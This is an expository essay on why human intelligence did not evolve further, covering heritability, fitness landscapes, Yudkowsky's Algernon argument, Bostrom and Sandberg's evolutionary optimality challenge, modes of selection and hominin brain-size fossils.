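# Why evolution did not make humans smarter: local optimum or hard ceiling

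## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Over roughly two million years, the brains of human ancestors grew much larger, and their descendants learned to talk, farm, write and do mathematics. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have asked why evolution took human intelligence this far and no further. Some think that in the ancestral environment, the conditions of mostly hunting and gathering under which most human traits evolved, the drawbacks of higher intelligence outweighed its benefits or natural selection could not reach it. Others hold that humans are already near a true limit on thinking. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to raise human intelligence by medical or genetic means, or to forecast how capable machines can become, because the constraints that stopped evolution may not apply to engineers.

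The question is why the average person is not as clever as today's cleverest one in a hundred. This is puzzling because intelligence seems to have everything that natural selection needs: it is useful, it varies, and much of the variation is genetic. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to get more schooling, better jobs, higher incomes and better health. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on schools and salaries, since *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a connection in wild animals too. On the IQ scale, which testers set to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 44 scores 130 or more. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of twins and siblings that attribute 60 to 80% of the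 variation in intelligence to genes.

### Two senses of intelligence

When psychologists compare people's intelligence, they usually mean the general factor, or *g*. Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea, observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, condenses that pattern into a single dimension. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, *g* typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in performance across a set of tests. Researchers have reported similar factors in other primates, mice, dogs and some birds.

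But *g* describes how the members of a group differ. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses that *g* is a feature of the sample and does not measure how general any one agent's abilities are. If everyone had exactly the same ability, however great, *g* would vanish, because there would be no differences to summarize. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. That figure likewise describes how the models differ from one another and does not measure how the best of them compares with a person.

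Comparing species or machines requires a broader definition of intelligence, as the ability to solve new problems. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review, counts this among the definitions closest to consensus.

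The two senses are easy to confuse. Nearly all the genetic evidence is about differences in test scores among living people, while the puzzle is about the level the whole species reached. Applying that evidence to the puzzle means assuming that quick and slow people differ in the same kind of way as humans and apes, or as humans and some possible smarter mind. That assumption may be partly true, but it needs an argument each time it is used.

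### Fitness and selection coefficients

Fitness is expected contribution to later generations. The word "expected" excludes luck, so if lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood, the twins still had the same fitness. Population geneticists mostly work with relative fitness, and *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives its simplest form. The ordinary type has a fitness of 1. A variant with relative fitness *w* that makes up a share *p* of the population will, on average, make up *pw*/*w̄* of the next generation, where *w̄* is the population's mean fitness.

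The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage or disadvantage that a variant gives its carriers, so here *s* = *w* − 1. Suppose 10% of a population carries a variant with *s* = 0.01, a 1% advantage. The share of carriers in the next generation is 0.10 × 1.01 ÷ 1.001, or 10.09%. The increase is small, but the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% every generation, and half the population carries the variant after about 220 generations, or about 6,400 years.

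Ancient DNA now allows direct estimates of selection coefficients (*s*). Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked variants through the genomes of 15,836 people from the past 18,000 years. The variant behind blood group B rose from almost zero to about 10% in 6,000 years, with *s* = 2.7%. The *CCR5-Δ32* variant, two copies of which now give complete resistance to HIV-1, had *s* = 1.2%. Among the variants with the firmest evidence of selection, the median was 0.86%. These are strong cases, and they cluster in genes for immunity. Most variants that affect the brain have coefficients too small to detect one at a time.

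### Heritability, polygenic traits and polygenic scores

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that comes from genetic differences between its members. It does not measure how much genes contribute to building the trait. Genes build hands with five fingers, yet much of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with power tools and other machines, an example from *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence*. Heritability can also change with circumstances. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* (Procopio, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) puts the heritability of *g* at about 50% and notes that it increases as children develop.

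The term "heritability" began in the 1930s as a tool for breeders, as *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* recounts. Breeders want to know narrow-sense heritability, the share of variation in a trait due to genetic effects that simply add together, because it predicts the response to selection. The expected gain in the next generation is narrow-sense heritability multiplied by the difference between the parents' average, with each parent weighted by number of offspring, and the whole population's average.

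If the narrow-sense heritability of IQ is one half and parents average 0.02 points above the population mean, the mean rises by 0.01 points per generation. At 29 years a generation, that adds up to about 3.5 points in 10,000 years and nearly 700 points in two million. The larger figure is not realistic, because the IQ scale means nothing that far out and no population keeps the same heritability for so long. Still, slight but steady selection for higher IQ would have been enough to raise the average far beyond its present level, so either something opposed that selection or there was none for most of that time.

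Intelligence is a polygenic trait, meaning that thousands of genetic variants influence it, most of them very slightly. Van den Berg and colleagues combined data on 490,700 people and found 620 separate locations in the genome with a statistically significant link to test scores. Lin and Plomin (2025) point out in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* that the common variants with the largest effects each account for less than 0.05% of the variation. Some rare variants that damage genes have much larger effects, and these lower scores.

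A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. If each copy of one variant adds 0.2 points, each copy of a second adds 0.1, and each copy of a third subtracts 0.1, then someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. Real scores use far more variants, with weights estimated in large samples of living people. Lin and Plomin's score, which used about 1.1 million variants, predicted 12% of the variation in general ability among British people in early adulthood. People with identical scores would still differ in IQ with a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, so the score is of very little use for predicting one person's IQ. Polygenic scores are more informative about the averages of large groups, which is why geneticists apply them to ancient DNA. But the weights come from industrial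 societies, and Akbari and colleagues caution that it remains unclear how the effects measured there relate to whatever was adaptive in the past.

### Fitness landscapes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a picture of evolution that biologists still use. It represents possible genotypes as points on a landscape, where neighbouring points differ by a single gene and height is fitness. A population is a small cluster of points on a hillside. Mutation and the mixing of genes scatter new points around the cluster, and selection thins out the lower ones, so the cluster moves uphill until it reaches the nearest peak. There may be a much higher peak across the valley, but the population would have to move downhill first to reach it, and selection removes the less fit genotypes that lie along the way.

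A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, though a larger set of changes might. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the human appendix as a likely example. Appendicitis often kills without surgery, so having no appendix might well have raised fitness. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily than a larger one, so each step towards losing the organ lowers fitness.

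The landscape picture has known faults. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, notes that Wright himself admitted an accurate version would need about 9,000 dimensions, even with the low gene counts of his day. A valley that blocks the way on a flat map may have a path around it in thousands of dimensions. Some biologists also doubt that selection optimizes at all, and think it mostly weeds out what is not good enough. So the landscape explains what being stuck would mean, but it isn't evidence that human brains are stuck.

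Height in this picture represents fitness, and a peak of fitness need not be a peak of intelligence. If a second map of the same ground used height to represent intelligence, its peaks might be in quite different places. A population at the top of a fitness hill could be only halfway up a slope on the intelligence map, with several smarter designs one step away, each slightly worse at leaving descendants.

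A little algebra gives the same result. Let *B*(*x*) be the amount that intelligence of level *x* adds to fitness and *C*(*x*) the amount it takes away. In the simple case of a single peak, selection moves *x* to the point where one more unit adds as much as it takes away, *B*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*), and holds it there. At that point *B* is still rising and *x* is far below any maximum. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Bostrom and colleagues. If food becomes easier to get, this energy use reduces fitness less, and the balance point moves up although nothing about brains has changed.

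The usefulness of intelligence in modern life also does not establish how it affected fitness. People value income and schooling, but natural selection favors a trait only if it leads to more descendants. Schooling surely helped people in Iceland succeed over the last century, but Akbari and colleagues note that selection lowered the genetic predictor of years of schooling there.

### Four possible answers

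Why is the average not higher? There are four basic possibilities:

- More intelligence did not pay. In the ancestral environment it cost at least as much fitness as it brought.
- More intelligence would have paid, but natural selection could not reach it.
- More intelligence paid and was on its way, but there has not been enough time.
- No mind can have much more than humans already have.

The first three correspond closely to Bostrom and colleagues' scheme for judging proposed enhancements of any human trait. If an enhancement is so beneficial, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" The same reasoning underlies the Algernon argument, which holds that any simple and large gain in intelligence must also reduce fitness in some way. One acceptable reply is that the trade-offs have changed since the ancestral environment, and another is that people value something that does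 not increase fitness. Both replies imply that the trait gave our ancestors no net fitness advantage.

Their remaining replies concern what evolution is able to do. Evolution may be trapped on a local optimum, or it may be unable to produce the trait at all. For example, organisms could probably never have evolved fast silicon chips to assist their neurons, however useful the chips might have been. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this kind of explanation works only if no other route led to the same ability. Evolution may also lag, and the standard example is the ability to digest milk as an adult. *The genomic history of the Middle East* reports selection coefficients of 1.6 to 1.8% for the European variant and 1.1% for an Arabian one. Selection has favoured the ability for 5,000 to 10,000 years, yet only about 35% of the world's adults have it.

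Their scheme is meant to explain how an improvement could be available and still not have evolved. It doesn't cover the claim that no mind can be much smarter than ours, because if that claim is right, no large improvement is available.

These answers lead to different predictions. If extra intelligence gave no net reproductive advantage, the variants that raise it should have drawbacks, or its benefits should have levelled off under ancestral conditions. If selection could not reach it, the intermediate steps should be harmful or impossible to grow, and other lineages or engineers may have found a better design that human ancestors could not evolve. If time was short, ancient DNA should show a population still evolving toward higher intelligence. More than one answer can be true. For example, a more efficient way to wire a brain might exist, but only beyond intermediate steps that reduce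 fitness. Extra intelligence would then have given no net advantage because selection could not reach the efficient design.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who say human intelligence has hit a ceiling may mean any of three limits, and evidence for one may not support another.

A ceiling on human brains is a limit on what the human body plan can support, given its skull, blood supply, way of growing and basic wiring. There would be evidence for a ceiling if additional favourable genetic variants stopped raising intelligence past some point, or if gains past some level always caused damage elsewhere. The average human brain cannot be at the limit, because one person in 44 scores above 130 on IQ tests.

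A ceiling on nervous tissue would limit any animal that thinks with neurons. The relevant evidence is how fast a neuron can signal, how small it can be and how little energy it can use before noise swamps the signal, and whether distantly related animals have reached the same physical limits. An animal whose neurons did far better on the same energy would be evidence against such a ceiling, but an intelligent computer would not, because it has no neurons.

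A ceiling on any mind would bind every system that pursues goals, whatever it is made of. Of the three ceilings, only this one amounts to the last of the four answers, because a ceiling on human brains or on nervous tissue still leaves room for a better design that natural selection could not reach. Some limit on all minds surely exists, since no physical system has unlimited energy or computes instantly. The claim at issue is that this limit lies just above the human level, which a proof that some limit exists would not show. A result in physics or mathematics that put the limit near human performance would support the claim, as would a long record of engineered minds, with varied designs and increasing resources, all stalling at about the same level. One engineered mind that clearly outdid people across a wide range of environments would refute it, but would not affect the case for a ceiling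 on neurons or on human brains.

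## The argument that easy gains in intelligence would already have evolved

Even if human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling, the Algernon argument gives a general reason to doubt that it is easy to raise. The argument began as a warning to people who hoped to improve their brains with surgery or drugs. It also bears on why evolution did not make humans smarter, because anyone who accepts it must suppose that each easy improvement humans lack would have had some disadvantage.

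### Yudkowsky's law and Gwern's loopholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, published the idea as a teenager in November 1996. His announcement to a mailing list, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), applied it to "any simple enhancement of the human mind". The web page, *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which he revised in 1999, has the narrower wording that people now quote: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes the mouse and then a man brilliant, but both later lose what they gained.

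Yudkowsky described the human brain as both in evolutionary flux and at a local optimum. By flux he meant that the brain had grown and taken on new functions so recently that most of its mental machinery is young. He reasoned that young machinery should have few parts so interdependent that they make further evolution difficult. But he also thought that all the major mutations had already happened and that evolution could now produce only a slow rise in average IQ. If a simple mutation could still greatly increase intelligence, he argued, it must have side effects that outweigh the benefit.

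If the brain changed recently, selection has had little time to perfect it, which weakens the claim that easy gains would already have evolved. Whether every useful mutation has already occurred also depends on how large the ancestral population was, and nobody can determine that by looking at the brain.

Yudkowsky wrote that people could outwit his law, but not "by accident". He compared it to Murphy's law, which engineers need to know so that they can design around it. In a post the next year, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he listed three ways in which higher intelligence might lower fitness. First, an angry mob might lynch the genius, or the genius might decide that some things matter more than having children. Second, the improvement might run into a bodily limit, such as the width of the mother's hips or the energy that neurons use. Third, one mental ability might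 improve at the expense of another.

He considered the trade-off between abilities the most important, and illustrated it with arithmetic. Suppose an ability works by searching through a branching tree of possibilities, and each end point needs one neuron. Looking ten steps ahead with two options at each step then takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, neurons. Doubling the neurons adds one more step, a gain of 10%. With four options at each step, ten steps take about a million neurons, and doubling them adds only half a step. So if this ability took over all the neurons of an equally large one, the brain would lose the other ability entirely and improve this one by only 5%. This result depends on the branching tree. If the quality of an ability rose in proportion to its neurons, the takeover would double it. The arithmetic shows that a brain could face trade-offs this bad, but not how common they are.

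The argument reached a wider audience through "The Algernon Argument", an essay by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on nootropics, the drugs and supplements people take to sharpen their thinking. Gwern's website dates the essay to 2010. Gwern used the law to explain why most supplements do so little for healthy people, and found a loophole in each part of its wording. An intervention might work if it is complicated, if its effect is small, or if it reduces reproductive success in a way the user doesn't mind.

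The supplements Gwern chose fit these loopholes fairly closely. Melatonin, a hormone that helps people fall asleep, seemed reasonable because our ancestors had no electric light, and vitamin D because they spent much more time in the sun. Piracetam, which some people take to improve memory, fit only because its effects are slight. Gwern thought that correcting iodine and iron deficiencies had raised IQ by roughly ten points, but that nutrition researchers had since looked hard for another gain of that size and found none.

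Meanwhile, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had turned the same idea into a question about any human trait. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), they defined an enhancement as an intervention that raises some function above its normal healthy range or adds a new capacity, such as a magnetic sense. An enhancement can therefore be useless, as extra sweating would be for most people. They originally asked of every enhancement why evolution had not already supplied it, a question they called the evolutionary optimality challenge. The 2021 version, which they wrote with Matthew van der Merwe, is limited to beneficial enhancements, which is an improvement because the absence of a useless one needs no explanation.

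Bostrom and Sandberg's question is also easier to defend than Yudkowsky's law, which says that every simple, major improvement would reduce fitness. They ask anyone who proposes an improvement to explain why humans lack it, but leave open whether it would reduce fitness.

### The premises

Suppose someone proposes a change to the brain that would make people more intelligent. The case against it needs four premises:

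1. More intelligence would have raised fitness in the ancestral environment, if nothing else about people had changed.
2. Mutation could have produced the change, either at once or through small steps that each raised fitness.
3. Selection was strong enough, and had enough time, to spread it.
4. What was costly then is costly now, by the standards of the people who would undergo the change.

If the first three premises are true and the change had no drawbacks, people would already have it. They do not, so it must have had drawbacks that reduced fitness at least as much as the extra intelligence increased it. This conclusion, Yudkowsky's law, is about the ancestral environment, and it becomes a warning to patients only when premise 4 is added.

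Premises 2 and 3 explain why Yudkowsky's wording needs both "simple" and "major". Mutation could plausibly produce a simple change, and selection would strongly favour a change with a major effect on a useful trait. People who repeat the argument often leave these steps out. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, reports a common version from debates about which research to fund: higher cognitive performance is better, so evolution has already optimized for it, so simple changes to brain chemistry are unlikely to improve it. The first "so" assumes that "better" means "fitter" and that selection could reach whatever was fitter.

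Even the full argument implies only that a gain in intelligence would have reduced fitness in other ways by as much as it raised it. Both effects could have been small even if the gain in intelligence was large. Suppose ten extra IQ points would have raised ancestral fitness by 1%. A mutation that added ten points but made children 1% less likely to survive to adulthood would then have had no net advantage. Modern hospitals might prevent all of those extra deaths, and people with the mutation would keep the ten points.

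The argument also doesn't show that humans are close to the highest possible intelligence. Premises 2 and 3 concern changes that mutation could produce and selection could spread, so the conclusion doesn't apply to a redesign that requires many simultaneous changes, or to a mind built from other materials. Yudkowsky himself expected engineers to combine changes that are harmful individually but helpful together, which evolution would need eons to assemble.

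The law also does not apply to most of the genetic differences behind people's test scores. Mutation can clearly produce variants that raise scores slightly, because living people carry them, but no single one has a major effect. Combining thousands of them would have a major effect, but it would not be a simple change. Perhaps selection has not already combined them because they also have harmful effects, or perhaps only because selection on each one was very weak.

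### Which premise each answer denies

Bostrom and Sandberg's three kinds of answer are altered trade-offs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance. They used the same scheme in 2008 but called the first two "changed tradeoffs" and "evolutionary restrictions".

A trait that was a net disadvantage for our ancestors may be an advantage now because the trade-offs have altered. Some resources may have become easier to get. Food is the main example, and surgeons can now deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. People may also need different abilities now. Bostrom and colleagues point out that there has been little specific selection for reading or formal mathematics, so fairly minor changes to the brain might improve these skills greatly, perhaps by taking cortex away from smell or from navigation by landmarks. Changes to attention might help too, since noticing movement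 at the edge of vision helped foragers spot predators but distracts people doing desk work.

If energy limited intelligence, cheap food could allow higher overall ability. But an engineer who made people better at algebra and worse at finding their way home would make them better suited to modern life, not necessarily more intelligent in the broad sense.

Bostrom and colleagues divide evolutionary incapacity into fundamental inability, local optima and lags.

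Premise 2 is false in cases of fundamental inability, where no series of mutations leads to the trait. One example is a published design for artificial red blood cells that would let a person hold their breath for 3.8 hours. The design requires materials and pressures that no living body can produce.

Premise 2 also fails at a local optimum, because the route to the trait passes through less fit forms. Inheritance can create a similar trap. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But when both parents have one copy, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two, so selection cannot produce a population in which everyone has exactly one, though a clinic that screened embryos could.

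Evolutionary lag is an objection to premise 3, because a beneficial variant can take a long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant with a 0.1% advantage would need 9,200 generations, or about 270,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them. They describe the variant as recessive, but the figure fits a variant that helps people who have only one copy. A recessive variant would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have the two copies needed to benefit.

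Value discordance is a different kind of answer. On this view, the change lowers fitness and may still do so today, and premise 4 is wrong only in its last clause, that people would count this as a drawback. For example, contraception reduces the number of descendants, and people use it for that reason. Compassion is another example. An unusually compassionate forager might have spared enemies who later returned, or been unable to threaten revenge convincingly. Those effects would have lowered the forager's own fitness but been good for nearly everyone else.

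Anyone who answers that evolution had other priorities has to name the effect that lowers fitness. Suppose a pill improves memory, and this answer is the only available explanation for why humans don't already have such a memory. The pill must then do something that reduces fitness, and until someone identifies that effect, it could be something trivial or a disease that takes decades to appear. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which researchers genetically engineered to have better memory and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. That sensitivity would probably have been a handicap in the wild, and a person might well refuse a better memory that came with it.

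*What is Algernon's Law?*, an online essay that criticizes loose uses of the law, applies value discordance to intelligence by noting that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in modern populations. This is good evidence that higher intelligence does not bring higher fitness in societies with long schooling and reliable contraception, but it tells us little about foragers, who had neither. To explain why intelligence stopped where it did, value discordance would need a reason why smarter people left no more descendants in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky suggests a genius who loses interest in children, but this is a guess without supporting data.

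### Two proposals

Bostrom and colleagues describe four possible outcomes of their test. If nobody can plausibly explain why humans lack the trait, doctors should be very cautious about trying to add it. If the best explanation implies that the trait would be harmful, they should expect the treatment to fail or backfire. If several explanations compete, they should consider what each implies and how likely it is. If a convincing explanation shows that humans would lack the trait even though it would be good for them, evolution gives no special reason for pessimism, although the treatment may still fail for ordinary medical reasons.

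The first question about a hypothetical treatment that slightly prolongs brain growth in infancy is whether the result would have been useful. Bostrom and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans. If all of that correlation came from larger brains making people smarter, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add about six IQ points. Some of the correlation probably has other causes, which would make the true gain smaller, but it is reasonable to suppose there would still be some gain.

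Evolution could almost certainly have made the same change. The brains of human ancestors grew much larger over two million years, so mutations that increase brain growth must have occurred and spread many times. Neither inability nor lack of time seems to explain why brain growth doesn't continue a little longer.

The remaining explanation is that greater intelligence had drawbacks, and there are obvious candidates. The brain accounts for about 60% of a newborn's metabolism, according to Bostrom and colleagues, and a longer period of immaturity was much more dangerous before modern food supplies and medicine. Both drawbacks are now smaller, so Bostrom and colleagues approve the proposal because the trade-off has changed.

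The case for an enhancement depends on having correctly identified all the important costs that kept it from evolving. Brain growth may also slow when it does because the connections between neurons have to settle before a child can learn certain skills, and plentiful food would not change that. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a trait may have failed to evolve for more than one sufficient reason, but in their scheme one good reason is enough to remove the warning against enhancing it. That standard is acceptable for deciding what to investigate, but far too weak for deciding what to give to infants.

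A stimulant that cuts the need for sleep is a harder case. Extra waking hours seem clearly useful, though they would have been less useful to people without artificial light. Evolution could presumably have made this change too, since the brain regulates its own sleep and a mutation could alter the chemistry involved. The question is again what disadvantages the extra hours would have had.

Humans may have evolved to need so much sleep because it saves energy. If that is its main purpose, a well-fed person can do with less, and the evolutionary argument does not count against stimulants. But sleep has other functions that biologists do not understand well. If one of them is maintenance that the brain cannot do while awake, skipping sleep does as much harm now as it did on the savannah. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about caffeine and modafinil, a prescription drug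 that promotes wakefulness.

Gwern viewed modafinil more favourably, arguing that because weight loss is among its side effects, the drug seems to work by burning more calories, which are now plentiful. This identifies one drawback that matters less than it once did, but it doesn't show that there are no others, so Bostrom and colleagues have the stronger case. The two analyses use much the same reasoning but reach different conclusions about the drug because the method's results depend on the user's biological assumptions. Deciding between the two explanations of sleep would require measuring what happens to people who go without sleep for long periods, and those measurements would answer the practical question directly.

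The evolutionary challenge applies to lasting traits, such as needing less sleep every night of one's life. Taking a stimulant for one night shift is a much smaller change, and even serious drawbacks to permanent short sleep would not make it a bad decision.

### Objections and replies

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a simple change must be within reach of mutation. A change can be physically easy but genetically very difficult. A surgeon can put an electrode in a particular spot in an hour, but genes work by influencing how cells grow and divide. Many arrangements of matter that would work well as a brain could not grow from any embryo. The fact that humans never evolved the equivalent of an implant or an operation is therefore hardly evidence against it.

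Defenders of the argument can reply that this objection doesn't exempt most drugs. Piracetam, for example, seems to affect signalling by acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons use to communicate. The body already makes acetylcholine, the receptors that detect it and the enzyme that breaks it down, and mutations can alter all three. If more acetylcholine signalling were better, it is hard to see why selection would not have increased it. Gwern made this point against critics, and it has some merit.

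A mutation that raises acetylcholine is present from conception and, unless further mutations restrict it, may act in the muscles and gut as well as the brain. An adult can instead take a pill for an afternoon and stop if it does harm. A mutation may also be harmful by itself but helpful in combination with others, and selection would remove it before the combination could form. So the argument is strongest against drugs that permanently turn up something the body already regulates, and weaker against interventions limited to particular times and parts of the body.

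Other critics object that the argument would also rule out interventions that work. Infectious disease was among the most powerful selective forces on our ancestors, yet penicillin, a fairly simple molecule, cures infections that immune systems often could not. A doctor in 1920 could have used the Algernon argument to dismiss the idea of such a drug, on the grounds that humans would already produce the molecule if it were any good. Iodized salt looks like an even clearer counterexample, because it is cheap, simple and good for the brain. Brauner cites iodine and coffee as reasons to think the argument is weak.

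The usual reply is that penicillin, iodine and coffee each fit a recognized exception. Mould makes penicillin with a chain of enzymes that animals lack, and our ancestors would have had to acquire the whole chain before getting any benefit. Even then, bacteria would have evolved resistance, as they did within years of the drug's mass use. Iodine is an element, so no mutation could let the body make it. *What is Algernon's Law?* gives iodized salt as an example of technology doing what evolution could not. Adding iodine to a diet that lacks it also restores normal function, so it doesn't count as an enhancement under Bostrom and Sandberg's definition. Coffee does work on healthy people, but its effect is modest and comes partly from postponing sleep.

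Each of these replies is correct, but if every success is classed as an exception after the fact, no discovery could ever count against the law. Defenders of the law can avoid this by saying in advance what would count against it. One example would be a drug that acts on the brain's ordinary signalling and gives healthy, well-fed adults a large and lasting gain in general intelligence, without increasing energy use or harming health, sleep or fertility. Such a drug would be very hard to explain as an exception. Gwern observes that decades of research have produced nothing like it, which supports the law.

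Failed attempts to improve the brain are weaker evidence for the argument if something else could explain them. In a discussion of Gwern's essay on the programmers' site Hacker News, *Algernon's Law* (kiba, 2012), one commenter proposed the simpler explanation that medicine is hard. An intelligent person with no mechanical experience, tools or instructions who tries to fix a car that is behaving oddly will probably ruin a couple of engines first. Similarly, researchers who do not understand the brain will mostly fail to improve it, whether or not evolution has left easy improvements behind.

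This objection shows that a list of failed drugs is not evidence for the law, since both explanations predict such a list. Bostrom and Sandberg also start from the difficulty of medicine. They cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, and infer that enhancement should be even harder. Telling the explanations apart requires looking at interventions that do make healthy animals or people more capable. If medicine is merely hard, some of these should have no serious drawbacks. If Yudkowsky was right, nearly all of the simple and major ones should have a drawback that would have reduced fitness in the ancestral environment. The Doogie mice fit his prediction, but they are a single case, and nobody measured their reproductive success in the wild.

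In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (Powell and Buchanan, 2011), the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object to the "master engineer analogy", the picture of evolution that they think lies behind such reasoning. On this picture, natural selection produces designs that are optimal both functionally and morally. They argue that constraints severely limit how far unassisted evolution can produce what people rightly value, and that deliberate genetic modification could remove those constraints. In an interview quoted in a New Atlantis article critical of his position, Buchanan says that people who hold the master engineer view see an organism as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". People who see an organism that way will expect any change to it to end in disaster.

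Bostrom and colleagues reply that they liken evolution to a great engineer only to ask where the likeness fails, and each of the three kinds of answer describes one way it does. They add that an exaggerated respect for evolution would make their test err on the side of caution. A proposal that passes even when the user overrates evolution merits more confidence, though the user will also wrongly suspect some harmless improvements of having a hidden drawback. Powell and Buchanan accept that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain some truth, and they call for cautionary rules of their own, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests.

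The reply works for a doctor deciding whether to try a treatment, because excessive caution about a drug usually does less damage than recklessness, but it doesn't help explain why humans are not more intelligent. There, a false alarm blames a drawback that never existed, when the real reason was that the right mutations never came together or that selection was too weak to spread them. The absence of higher intelligence is therefore not evidence that higher intelligence had drawbacks. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as the energy that brains use, the dangers of birth, or the health and fertility of people who carry the variants that raise test scores.

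## Whether selection favoured more intelligence, enough intelligence, or more than one's rivals

Whether greater intelligence had drawbacks for human ancestors depends partly on how selection acted on it. Selection may have favoured ever more intelligence, some intermediate amount, or more than other people had. Each possibility implies a different history of how intelligence changed. Fossil skulls preserve part of the actual history, but they show brain size, not how well brains worked.

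### Directional, stabilizing and relative selection

The rule used earlier to predict the response to selection is the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*. Here *R* is the gain per generation, *h*² is narrow-sense heritability, and *S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average intelligence and the population's. *S* depends on the fitness curve, *W*(*z*), which gives the expected fitness of a person with intelligence *z*.

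Under directional selection for higher intelligence, fitness rises with IQ across the whole range of people alive. If the rise is linear and each extra IQ point adds one part in 10,000 to relative fitness, *S* is that slope times the variance of IQ: 0.0001 × 15², or 0.0225 points. By the earlier calculation, selection of about this strength would have raised average IQ far beyond its present level if it had continued for two million years. So if selection was directional and intelligence still stopped increasing, either growing disadvantages cancelled the benefit or some barrier kept selection from raising intelligence further.

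Under stabilizing selection, the curve peaks at an intermediate optimum, *θ*. A common formula is *W*(*z*) = exp[−(*z* − *θ*)²/2*ω*²], where *ω* sets the width of the peak. If the population's average is *z̄*, then *S* = 225(*θ* − *z̄*)/(*ω*² + 225) for IQ, so selection moves the average towards the optimum from either side until it gets there. With *ω* = 60, a person 15 points from the optimum has about 3% lower fitness, and half of any gap between the average and the optimum closes in about 23 generations, or less than 700 years. Even mild stabilizing selection would therefore keep a population near its optimum, provided it had enough genetic variation. On this view, average intelligence was close to the optimum for past conditions, which may differ from the optimum today.

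Under relative selection, fitness depends on *z* − *z̄*, a person's lead over rivals. In any one generation this looks like directional selection, because cleverer people leave more descendants in both cases. The difference appears as the average rises. Suppose each point above the current average adds 0.1% to fitness, and a brain *x* points better than the original lowers fitness by 0.005% × *x*². At *x* = 10, one more point would lower fitness as much as it raised it, so the average stops rising. By then the better brain has lowered everyone's fitness by 0.5%, and nobody is ahead, because their rivals have gained ten points too.

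Without that penalty, intelligence would keep rising, because selection for being smarter than one's rivals has no natural stopping point. Such selection can raise everyone's intelligence without increasing the average number of descendants. The ten-point gain is still real, and people may value it for other reasons.

A trait can also change when selection does not act on it directly. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) gives a more general equation by the geneticist Russell Lande. For two traits, such as brain size and fertility, the change in average brain size is *G*₁₁*β*₁ + *G*₁₂*β*₂. Each *β* measures how steeply fitness rises with one trait while the other stays constant, *G*₁₁ is the heritable variance in brain size, and *G*₁₂ is the genetic covariance between the two traits. Even if *β*₁ is zero, average brain size increases if *G*₁₂*β*₂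 is positive. A series of increasingly large skulls therefore does not prove that selection favoured larger brains.

### The fossil record of brain size

Hominins are humans and the extinct relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest, about seven million years ago, had brains of around 350 cm³ (Tattersall 2023, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*). *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cm³ for *Australopithecus* by about three million years ago, which is close to the volume in living great apes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give about 500 to 800 cm³ for *Homo habilis*, roughly 1,000 for Asian *Homo erectus*, and an average of 1,241 for early Neanderthals from Spain about 400,000 years ago.

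Our species' brains averaged 1,458 cm³ between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago, according to *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva and colleagues, 2023). But some lineages kept small brains. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species on the Indonesian island of Flores, had one of about 430 cm³.

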